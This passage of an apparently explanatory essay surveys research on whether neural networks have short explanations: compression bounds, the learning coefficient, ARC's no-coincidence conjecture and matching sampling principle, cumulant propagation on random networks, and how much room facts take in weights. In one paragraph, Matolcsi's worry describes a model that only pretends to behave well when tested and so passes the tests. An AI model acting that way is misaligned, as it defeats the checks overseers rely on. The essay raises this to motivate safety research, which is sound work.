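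A quantised network, like a zip file of the weights, is smaller but no easier to understand. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), *K* is the size of such a file, made by rounding the weights and running a general-purpose compression program on them. Quantisation does lower the benchmark for an explanation's length. If 140 billion bits are enough to specify a 70-billion-weight model that does the job, then by ARC's stopping rule an adequate explanation shouldn't need many more bits than that. This is an eighth of the space the weights take up at 16 bits each, but still 17.5 gigabytes.

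When Lotfi and colleagues compressed models more and more heavily, the models lost memorised facts from their training text sooner than they lost the ability to recognise structured patterns. This fits the optimists' view that learned rules have short descriptions, but suggests that facts need longer ones.

### Why training might settle on something simple

To argue from generalisation to short explanations, optimists must explain why training would produce a short rule when a long table fits the data equally well. Networks can learn tables, since large ones can fit training images with random labels. The usual answer is simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on simple functions among those that fit. One possible cause is that a rule depending on few weights leaves the others free to vary, so far more settings of the weights implement it than implement a table that needs every weight at a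 precise value. A search that starts from random weights would therefore be more likely to find the rule.

Language models provide some evidence for this. Lotfi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that language models favour simple number sequences even before training. When they trained models on text with the tokens of each sequence shuffled, the guarantees got worse, and the one for predicting the exact next token became vacuous, so the compressibility of the normal models came partly from structure in the text. Their claim that larger models are more compressible has weaker support. As models grew from 124 million to 849 million weights, the guaranteed loss fell only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, and the guarantee on how often the top prediction is wrong worsened slightly, from 96.41% to 96.51%. They had tuned only the smallest model thoroughly, so better figures for the larger ones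 may be possible.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how much room a solution takes up. The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If a network has two weights and its loss rises as *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If *w*₂ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. When each of *d* weights matters separately, λ = *d*/2, and redundancy makes λ smaller.

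A bigger region takes fewer bits to pick out, so λ also governs description length. Halving the tolerated error requires about λ more bits. Urdshals and colleagues proved that if a model can represent the true source of its data exactly, there is a two-part code whose extra length grows as λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. The corresponding term in the Bayesian information criterion is (*d*/2) log *n*, which overestimates the length when some of a network's weights don't matter. Scherlis and Belrose's measurements on Pythia match *d*/2, but their method mostly missed the directions that would make λ smaller.

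Urdshals and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5, then compared how fine a grid each model needed with an estimate of its λ. Over a large part of training, the two rose together almost linearly (*R*² = 0.98). The models therefore became harder to compress as they learned, which one would not expect if learning consisted mainly of replacing long tables with short rules. The test was also lenient, because a rise of 0.5 in the usual units means that the probability a model gives the right token typically falls by about 39%. Since nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, the agreement is better evidence about which networks are more compressible than about how short their descriptions could be.

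Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measure description length without encoding any weights. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same untrained network, training program and images, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob in batches. Both predict each batch using the network trained on the earlier ones, so predictable labels take few bits to send. At the end, Bob can train on all the labels and get exactly Alice's network. From the total number of bits sent, Yang and colleagues subtract the number the labels would have taken with the finished network's predictions. The difference is the extra bits needed because the network was still learning. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. On two standard image datasets,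 its correlation with the gap between training and test error was above 0.9.

Neither measure gives the content of an explanation. The learning coefficient is a single number, which is little help in understanding a network. Bob gets a full description of Alice's network, but he can use it only by repeating the training, the same difficulty that arose with AlphaZero. Both measures also treat a function as simple for a given network design if many settings of the weights produce it, and such a function may not be simple for a reader or easy to state in any other language.

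### Deleting weights for a reason

Pruning goes further than rounding by removing weights, usually those closest to zero. Researchers have long found that networks can lose many weights without performing much worse. Some networks contain "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that could have been trained on their own from the start. A pruned network has fewer parts to study, but each remaining weight is as hard to interpret as before.

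The blogger testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire found ignoring the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Different neurons are weak on different inputs, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the network could be removed. Tracing a single output involves about a twelfth as many neurons, but the description of the whole network gets no shorter.

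Deleting weights comes closer to explaining a network if there is a reason for deleting each one. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap, which is called superposition. Two unrelated features may then have a strong connection between them only because they overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In an earlier toy network, whose intended circuit they knew, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit. They have now trained a one-layer language model and scored its connections by how strongly each affects the output and whether the effect helps. They hope that identifying interference accurately would let them remove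 it and recover a sparser model that shows the circuits training was building.

Removing interference would make a network both shorter and easier to understand. How much it would help depends on how much of the network is interference, and the optimists disagree about that. Cammarata argues that the best-known examples of superposition in image networks were mistakes, and that what looked like arbitrary overlap was mostly neurons extending from one idea to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If most neurons are like this, researchers can study networks without untangling them first, but there is also less interference to remove.

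## The view that explanations exist but may be as long as the network

ARC now claims less than it hoped for in 2022, when Paul Christiano described for it "a very simple hope" that explaining a behaviour takes fewer parameters than the model has. Nobody could read an explanation with billions of parameters, but a computer could search for it alongside the model, since the explanation would be no larger than the model.

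Christiano rejected this hope because of Conway's Game of Life. Suppose someone runs the game from a random start and notices that activity in one place is correlated with activity in another. The reason might be gliders, shapes of five live cells that crawl diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so someone who knew only the rules would have to discover them. Other regularities could depend on bigger patterns, such as the 250-cell one mentioned earlier, which takes more bits to write down than the rules do. Still bigger patterns can matter too, so an explanation can be longer than the rules by any amount.

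Christiano got around this by comparing amounts of computation instead of lengths. Gliders can produce a strong correlation only if the grid is big enough for them to form often by chance. A search for patterns that uses as much computation as simulating the game on random cells should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they form in the simulation. A pattern too rare to turn up in such a search would usually be too rare to cause the correlation. He concluded that finding an explanation might take no more computation than finding the model and running it. He had no strong argument that this holds in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample.

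ARC has since brought back a limit on length, but only for part of the explanation, and it limits the rest by computing time instead. Both parts depend on a prior belief that there is always an explanation to find.

### Outrageous coincidences

That belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why his colleagues are often confident of statements they can't prove. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes up his answer, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation that makes the excess unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof. A real example is Chebyshev's bias, the fact that, in a certain sense, more primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians had a good idea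 why even when their only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

A trained network is also a surprising mathematical object, because its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. By Gowers's principle, something about the weights must account for the difference. Researchers disagree about this intuition, and the principle is stated so loosely that it is hard to argue about. ARC therefore proposed a precise version, a conjecture about circuits.

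The circuits are reversible, which means that every gate can run backwards and no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit *C* has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. It has the property *P*(*C*) if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of none at all is

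(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ e^(−2^*n*),

or about 1 in 10^445. The property is more common than this among real circuits, because some have it by design. A circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

ARC's conjecture is that there is an algorithm *V*, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

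- For every circuit *C* with the property *P*(*C*), some π whose length is polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

Without the second condition, *V* could accept everything. The 99% allows for reasons that aren't proofs. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n* with no visible pattern has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of having the property. Some of these circuits do have it, and there may be no further evidence to give for them, so *V* has to accept on this evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

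ARC first tried ordinary circuits that output TRUE for every input. This failed because many kinds of deep random circuit give the same output whatever the input, which makes the property unremarkable. The verifier also wouldn't have needed advice, since it could have tested a few inputs instead. In the reversible version, testing is infeasible for large *n* because a typical random circuit with *n* = 100 breaks the property on only about one in 2^100 of the relevant inputs.

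If the 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every puzzle with no solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this claim is false. The two are linked because one can turn any logic circuit into a reversible circuit that leaves the last *n* bits of its input unchanged when the logic circuit outputs TRUE and flips them all when it outputs FALSE. The reversible circuit then has the property exactly when the logic circuit never outputs TRUE.

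The conjecture is very hard to settle. It follows from NP = coNP, so a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. A proof is also unlikely. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because one can't expect to prove that no circuit has the property by chance. Support for it would have to come from a particular verifier that nobody manages to defeat. ARC says it might give up its belief that networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false for a reason that bears on explanations in general.

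Even if the conjecture is true, explanations could be much longer than the circuits they explain. Advice of polynomial length could be as long as the tenth power of the circuit's size. ARC believes that advice about as long as the circuit is probably enough, up to logarithmic factors, but this is not part of the conjecture.

### Two mathematical objections

The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for Gowers's principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Beyond the smallest sizes, the number of rows must be a multiple of four, and the conjecture is that one exists for every multiple of four. Mathematicians have found them at every multiple of four up to at least 664, although a crude count suggests there should be none with 100 rows. At that size, two random rows agree in exactly half their positions about 8% of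 the time. There are 4,950 pairs of rows and 2^10,000 possible grids, so if the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be about 10^(−2430).

Each Hadamard matrix comes with a construction that explains why it exists, so no single matrix contradicts the principle. But the constructions differ. One works when the number of rows is a power of two, another when it is one more than a suitable prime, and others came from computer searches. If Hadamard matrices exist at every multiple of four and nothing accounts for all of them together, mathematics contains an infinite series of coincidences.

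A defender of Gowers's principle can answer that the crude count covers the wrong candidates. Many searches consider only grids made of a few blocks in which one row determines the rest. These grids have far fewer conditions to meet for each free choice, and chance alone makes solutions likely at the sizes people have searched. But each condition becomes harder to meet as the grid grows, so this argument doesn't cover every size. ARC's conjecture is safer than Gowers's principle here because it requires a reason for each circuit separately, not a pattern across infinitely many.

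The other objection comes from Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, which suggests that some coincidences may also have no reason. But Gowers's principle is about reasons, not proofs, and people often accept a reason for something they can't prove, as with the digits of π. ARC also considers only finite questions. One could in principle check the circuit property by trying all 2^(2*n*) relevant inputs, and when ARC applies its ideas to arbitrary computer programs, it makes every program halt after a million steps. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a reason in these cases, though it leaves open whether one formal language could express every reason briefly. Mathematicians have had a formal language for proofs for more than a hundred years, but they haven't created one for heuristic arguments, which they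 have used for centuries.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC gives an example of how knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10^(−18). Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas sampling until a catastrophe occurs would take about 10^18.

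To state the principle, let *M*_θ(*x*) be the output of a network with weights θ on a random input *x*. Averaging 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's first version claims that for every network design there is an estimator 𝔾, and for every setting of the weights some advice π with |π| ≤ *O*(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε:

- 𝔾(θ, π, ε) takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
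- Its squared error is at most ε² Var[*M*_θ(*x*)].
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

The expression |π| ≤ *O*(|θ|) means that the advice is at most a constant number of times as long as the weights.

This version has a loophole. The advice could consist of the network's average output, written down to enough decimal places, and the estimator could copy it. To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, a random context *c*, and asks for the average over *x* with *c* held fixed. For a chess program, *c* might be the starting position and *x* the random choices made during a game. The advice has to be written before anyone knows *c*, and the accuracy condition becomes

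𝔼_*c*[(𝔾(θ, π, *c*, ε) − 𝔼_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² 𝔼_*c*[Var_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].

If *c* has 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible questions. Our 432-weight network is 13,824 bits long, and advice of that length has room for only 432 answers of 32 bits each, so copying the answers into the advice no longer works. The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over contexts. If it had to be accurate for every context, *c* could be an arbitrary computer program that the network then runs, and no advice written in advance could explain every such program.

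ARC has two reasons for limiting the advice to about the length of the weights. It wants to build up the advice while the network trains, which would take too much computation if the advice were much larger than the network. It also argues from the no-coincidence principle that an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence. This second reason is an intuition, not a proof. The constant factor also matters in practice, since advice a thousand times as long as the weights would satisfy the formula but be useless for a large model.

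The estimator reads both the weights and the advice. If the explanation includes everything the estimator reads, it is at least as long as the network, even when the advice is short. The advice is the information a general-purpose method needs, in addition to the weights, to work out what the network does.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although the principle depends on the term. If methods didn't have to be mechanistic, an ordinary sampler would come close to meeting the principle's other conditions with no advice. As a rough test, ARC asks whether a method avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. The deeper distinction, described earlier, is between deriving a result and observing it.

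Some advice is also hard to regard as an explanation. A training method might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output happens to be unusually high. No structure accounts for the high average, so ARC allows the advice to include the claim that these weights are a lucky draw, which the estimator must accept without checking. This fits with surprise accounting, in which selection alone can produce a coincidence. Checking such claims would multiply the estimator's running time by about |θ|, or a trillion for a network with a trillion weights.

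### What the advice can leave out

In the earlier example of a function that depends on only ten of its 100 binary inputs, the advice should identify the ten inputs but not include the fact that the output is 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The estimator can calculate that percentage by checking every combination, while a sampler needs about 10,000 random inputs to distinguish 49% reliably from 50%. With time for only 512 checks, the estimator can check half the combinations and assume the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler that runs 512 inputs. Knowing the structure helps only a little when computing time is short compared with the amount of unstructured detail, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general.

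Christiano's 2026 version makes this division of labour explicit. He now imagines a family of estimators, one for each computing budget *m*. The advice can be empty for a random network, but for a structured network it is the single explanation mentioned earlier, which has roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion weights. An algorithm would build this explanation during training, to make sense of the whole network rather than to answer a question chosen beforehand. The advice leaves out the network's endless unimportant details, which the estimator works out as its budget grows.

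The Game of Life is less of a problem under this scheme. Its rules take 200 bits, so the advice can't contain every pattern that matters. But an estimator with enough time to simulate many random grids also has time to look for gliders, and it can discover what the advice leaves out. This requires it to search systematically for structure, which is a lot to expect of a single algorithm that has to work for every program.

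The new version is also stronger than the old one. ARC used to accept that a network might contain logical facts with no explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. Christiano now thinks that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts absorbed from data may lack one. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, whose paper on random networks is discussed next, give a bold example of what this implies. Someone who knows how training selected two chess networks should be able to estimate how often one beats the other without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and from the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

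### Random networks, where no advice is needed

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, which can't be compressed but also contain no structure to point out. The matching sampling principle therefore predicts that an estimator can match sampling on an untrained network without advice, by reading the weights alone. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed this for wide, random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every value in one layer feeds every value in the next. They estimated the average of each output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

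A small logic circuit shows the idea behind their method. Suppose the circuit computes (*A* and *B*) and (*B* and *C*), where *A*, *B* and *C* are fair coin flips. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/16 as the chance that the circuit outputs true. The correct chance is 1/8, because all three coins must come up true. The product is too low because *B* appears in both brackets, which makes them correlated. If we also track the covariance between the brackets, which is 1/16, and add it to the product, we get 1/8.

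Cumulant propagation does the same for a network. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how three or more values vary together in ways that normally distributed values would not. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. When the network multiplies its values by weights and adds them up, the algorithm computes the new cumulants from the old ones with exact formulas. When the network replaces negative values with zero, the algorithm approximates this function by a polynomial that fits well where the values are likely to lie. It repeats these steps layer by layer and returns the average output without running the network on any input. The algorithm ignores cumulants above some order *K*, and a larger *K* gives a more accurate result but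 takes more computation.

For a network of width *n* (the number of values in each layer), sampling to an average squared error of about ε² takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of layers, a version of their algorithm reaches the same error in time proportional to *n*/ε². The theorem applies as *n* grows, when the required squared error is at most about 1/*n*². It also requires the function applied between layers to be a polynomial, although they think they can remove this condition.

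Experiments confirmed the advantage at ordinary sizes. For networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations; in running time, the algorithm was often slower than sampling because nobody had optimised it for real hardware.

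The gain was larger for rare events. Using about as much computing as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such event, and its estimates would be less accurate on average than a guess of zero.

The details of the method came from analysing its errors. A cumulant that involves the same value more than once is much larger than one whose values are all different, and it doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of these cumulants, along with one further correction, the error stopped falling with width and the method no longer matched sampling. A good estimate therefore depended on knowing which correlations matter. Theory can identify these once for all random networks of the same kind, but identifying them in a trained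 network may require advice.

ARC has also matched sampling on other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for random logic formulas, the overlap of many random half-spaces, and the permanents of random matrices (a quantity similar to a determinant but much harder to compute). These problems also have no learned parameters, so they need no advice.

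The successes suggested a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC measured this by cumulative squared error, which is infinite for sampling because the squared error with *N* samples falls like 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite total corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports estimators with a finite total for several problems, including random logic formulas, but also a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

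### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem of random networks to the public in a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average values in its last layer within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier of one half. Any method was allowed, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

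In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks had width 256 and 32 layers, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs.

One such entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), ran 66,048 fixed inputs through every network. The inputs all lie on a sphere and are spread so evenly that the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over them exactly equals its average over the whole sphere. On the public test networks, the entry scored 4.2 times better than the reference sampler. Its squared error was about 2.7 times lower, and the rest of the gain came from faster matrix multiplication, which left a third of the budget unused.

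It is unclear whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) should count this method as mechanistic. It passes the rough test because its inputs are fixed in advance and involve no randomness. But those inputs are chosen without using the weights, and the method relies on them being representative, which makes it much closer to polling than to finding a reason. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC said it was less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, and it judged that prize by what a method adds to ARC's understanding, not by score alone.

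*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries (jamesrahenry, 2026), indicates how far behind the mechanistic methods were. One team improved on cumulant propagation by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into at most four patterns per layer. This cut the squared error by 77% compared with stopping at the third order, but the error was still about eight times that of a fixed set of inputs like skye_nygaard's. The survey was written with the help of a language model and relies on the entrants' own measurements. The leading entry on the public board used an unpublished method, so the survey doesn't explain it.

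Depth is the main difficulty. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows roughly as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *n* is the width. *L*/*n* was 1/64 in their experiments with four layers and width 256, and 1/8 in Phase 1. In his own tests, jamesrahenry found that a simple analytic method and plain sampling were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 size. At a depth of 12, the analytic method was more accurate at every width he tried. The depth at which sampling matched the analytic method increased with width.

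To make cumulant methods more competitive in Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, which brings *L*/*n* back to 1/64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The prize ranking depends on a final run on unseen networks, so the public Phase 1 scores are only provisional evidence of which methods are best.

Phase 1 counts against the expectation that mechanistic methods would win in practice. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is the claim that a good mechanistic estimator exists, not that anyone can write one in a few weeks. Even for random networks, ARC's easiest case, matching sampling remains an open problem when the depth grows with the width, or when the network is narrow and the required accuracy increases.

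### From random to trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to show that if an estimator works at one point in training, a small addition to the advice will keep it working after the next weight update. An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests why this step is needed. They used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees cover only random weights and the trained network's weights stopped being random as it learned.

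In a trained network, a few specific high-order correlations may matter more than all the low-order ones, and the advice could specify which ones the estimator should track. ARC has worked out part of this for a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training changes only the second. A polynomial in the inputs approximates the value that the network computes just before its last step. The advice consists of tables of the polynomial's coefficients, which fit within the permitted length as long as sampling would use fewer runs than the hidden layer has values. The estimator must combine the tables in an infinite sum to get the average output. By late 2025 ARC had a method for this only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

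A more general idea brings ARC closer to the view that networks have short explanations. Suppose the advice is a compressed version of the weights that can be decompressed quickly. If everything that distinguishes a network from a random one also makes it compressible, then the compressed version has no structure left to explain and could be treated like a random network. An estimator that works for all incompressible networks would then work for every network, given the right compression. The explanation would be as long as the weights for a network that doesn't compress, and shorter the more structure a network has.

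ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The result could have a simple structure that governs everything the network does afterwards, while the weights themselves look random and don't compress. The advice would then have to describe that result instead of the weights. A trained network may never do anything so contrived, but ARC can't yet supply adequate advice even for the 432-weight network, and the largest trained network it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

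## The view that much of a network cannot be compressed

ARC tests its ideas on networks whose tasks can be specified in a line or two of code. The text a language model learns from, by contrast, is full of facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Sceptics about short explanations argue that a complete explanation has to include all of these facts. Some also doubt that a network's skills, such as arithmetic, have explanations much simpler than the network itself.

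### Facts with no explanation inside the network

GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack". David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out that the reason lies outside the network. Barack Obama won the 2008 presidential election, for economic and political reasons that had their own causes, going back to the Big Bang. An explanation of GPT-2 can't contain all that history, so it has to take as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity.

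An explanation without such facts would be incomplete. Each fact a language model has learned slightly lowers its loss on text where the fact comes up. Anyone who deduces the loss without knowing that "Obama" follows "Barack" will get a slightly high figure, and the error grows with every fact they leave out. The extreme case is the earlier network that memorises 1,000 coin tosses, where the only explanation is the list of results.

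Matolcsi worries most about where to stop accepting facts without explanation. If "Obama" following "Barack" needs no explanation, someone could say the same about a model behaving well whenever a tester asks it to. That would defeat the purpose of ARC's research, since a model only pretending to behave well would pass the same tests.

Paul Christiano answered in 2026 that an explanation may take facts about the data as given if they are simple. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" counts as simple because a tiny set of the model's weights represents it. The claim that the model always behaves nicely when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation may not take it as given. Christiano hopes that one could derive how well the model performs from a huge list of simple facts, corresponding very roughly to a subset of the model's weights.

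The explanation must still account for everything that is purely a matter of computation, such as how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances. If the loss makes the program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, the explanation should give that figure more accurately than playing out a number of games would. ARC can't do this yet, but this requirement makes its research programme easier to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained result an empirical regularity.

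The line between data and computation is less clear when a model uses a calculator, searches the internet or talks to people. Its success then depends partly on things outside its weights. Christiano would add facts about these things to the list, such as the fact that typing an expression into the calculator gives the right answer. He would find these facts by training a predictor to learn roughly what the model has learned about its surroundings. He admits that separating facts about the data from computation still takes a lot of work, and ARC has not yet tested his approach.

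ARC also considered having a second network generate the model's inputs, which would avoid facts about the world by turning questions about the model into pure mathematics. This only moves the problem to the second network, which would also have learned from real data. An ARC researcher who had hoped to postpone the issue eventually agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic safety application can avoid it.

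If we accept Christiano's answer, the sceptics are still right about length. The explanation includes the facts as premises, so it can't be shorter than the facts.

### How much room facts take up

Researchers can measure how much a network can store by training it on random data, whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented biographies of up to 20 million people, drawing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. With 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers to choose from, each person's details take about 47 bits to specify. Because the choices are random, no encoding can use fewer bits on average, so a network that knows the biographies must hold at least that much information per person in its weights.

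After enough training, networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a network with 100 million weights could store the facts about roughly four million of these people. Reaching 2 bits per weight took about 1,000 presentations of each fact, and networks given 100 presentations stored 1 bit per weight. The networks could also use the facts to answer questions, so they had not simply memorised sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

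Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits. They then calculated how many bits the trained model would save in encoding the strings. With few strings, the model saved nearly all the bits. As the number of strings grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

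These rates give a rough lower bound on the length of a complete explanation. A network with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. It can hold 2 GB of facts at 2 bits per weight, or 3.6 GB at 3.6 bits. If it is full, its shortest complete explanation has to include those facts, so it is at best four to eight times smaller than the weights. It would still be hundreds of thousands of times longer than an algorithm a few pages long.

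The bound depends on how researchers measure capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to much smaller networks, which learned random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Facts in a full network of 8 billion weights | 16 GB divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB | 4.4 |
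| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 2 GB | 8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 1 GB | 16 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB | 20 |

Some of the saving in the last column comes from unnecessary precision. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights to 8 bits lost no knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. An explanation containing 2 GB of facts is only four times smaller than the 8-bit weights, which take up 8 GB. Morris and colleagues likewise found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

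All these figures are capacities, and nobody has measured how much of its capacity a working language model uses. Networks learn facts much less efficiently from ordinary training text than from invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each fact as they did without the junk. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as much. Real facts are also partly predictable, so they take less capacity to store than random ones.

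On real text, Morris and colleagues found that as the training set grew, their models memorised less about individual passages and learned general patterns instead. A model trained on trillions of tokens may still store many facts, because the measurement leaves out anything that a reference model, trained on more text, predicts equally well. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, such as Obama's first name, therefore counts as a general pattern, although an explanation of the model still has to include it.

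Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions whose answers nobody could deduce, such as the year a little-known institution was founded, and put them to 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights (*R*² = 0.91). In mixture-of-experts models, this share depended more on the total number of weights than on the number used for each token.

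Li also checked whether newer models fit more facts into the same number of weights. On standard tests, which depend heavily on reasoning, the number of weights needed for a given score has halved about every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, scores on his questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. They actually rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that skills such as reasoning can be compressed but facts can't. His test doesn't measure what share of a model's weights store facts, because he chose questions of the kind that resist compression. His result fits the earlier finding that heavily compressed language models lost memorised facts before they lost structured patterns.

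If the reader already has an encyclopaedia containing the facts, the explanation only has to identify which ones the network has learned. For the invented biographies, this takes at most five bits per person, one for each attribute, instead of 47. The explanation becomes much shorter, but only because most of its content is now in the encyclopaedia.

### Collections of special-purpose rules

Li's result does not rule out short explanations of skills. Arithmetic is a natural test because the method children learn for adding numbers fits in a few lines. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a method in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules rather than following a general method or memorising the answers.

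They gave the models addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", and studied the ones the models got right. To find out which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They then kept the important parts working and fixed everything else at its average activity. This preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly the model favoured the right answer. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

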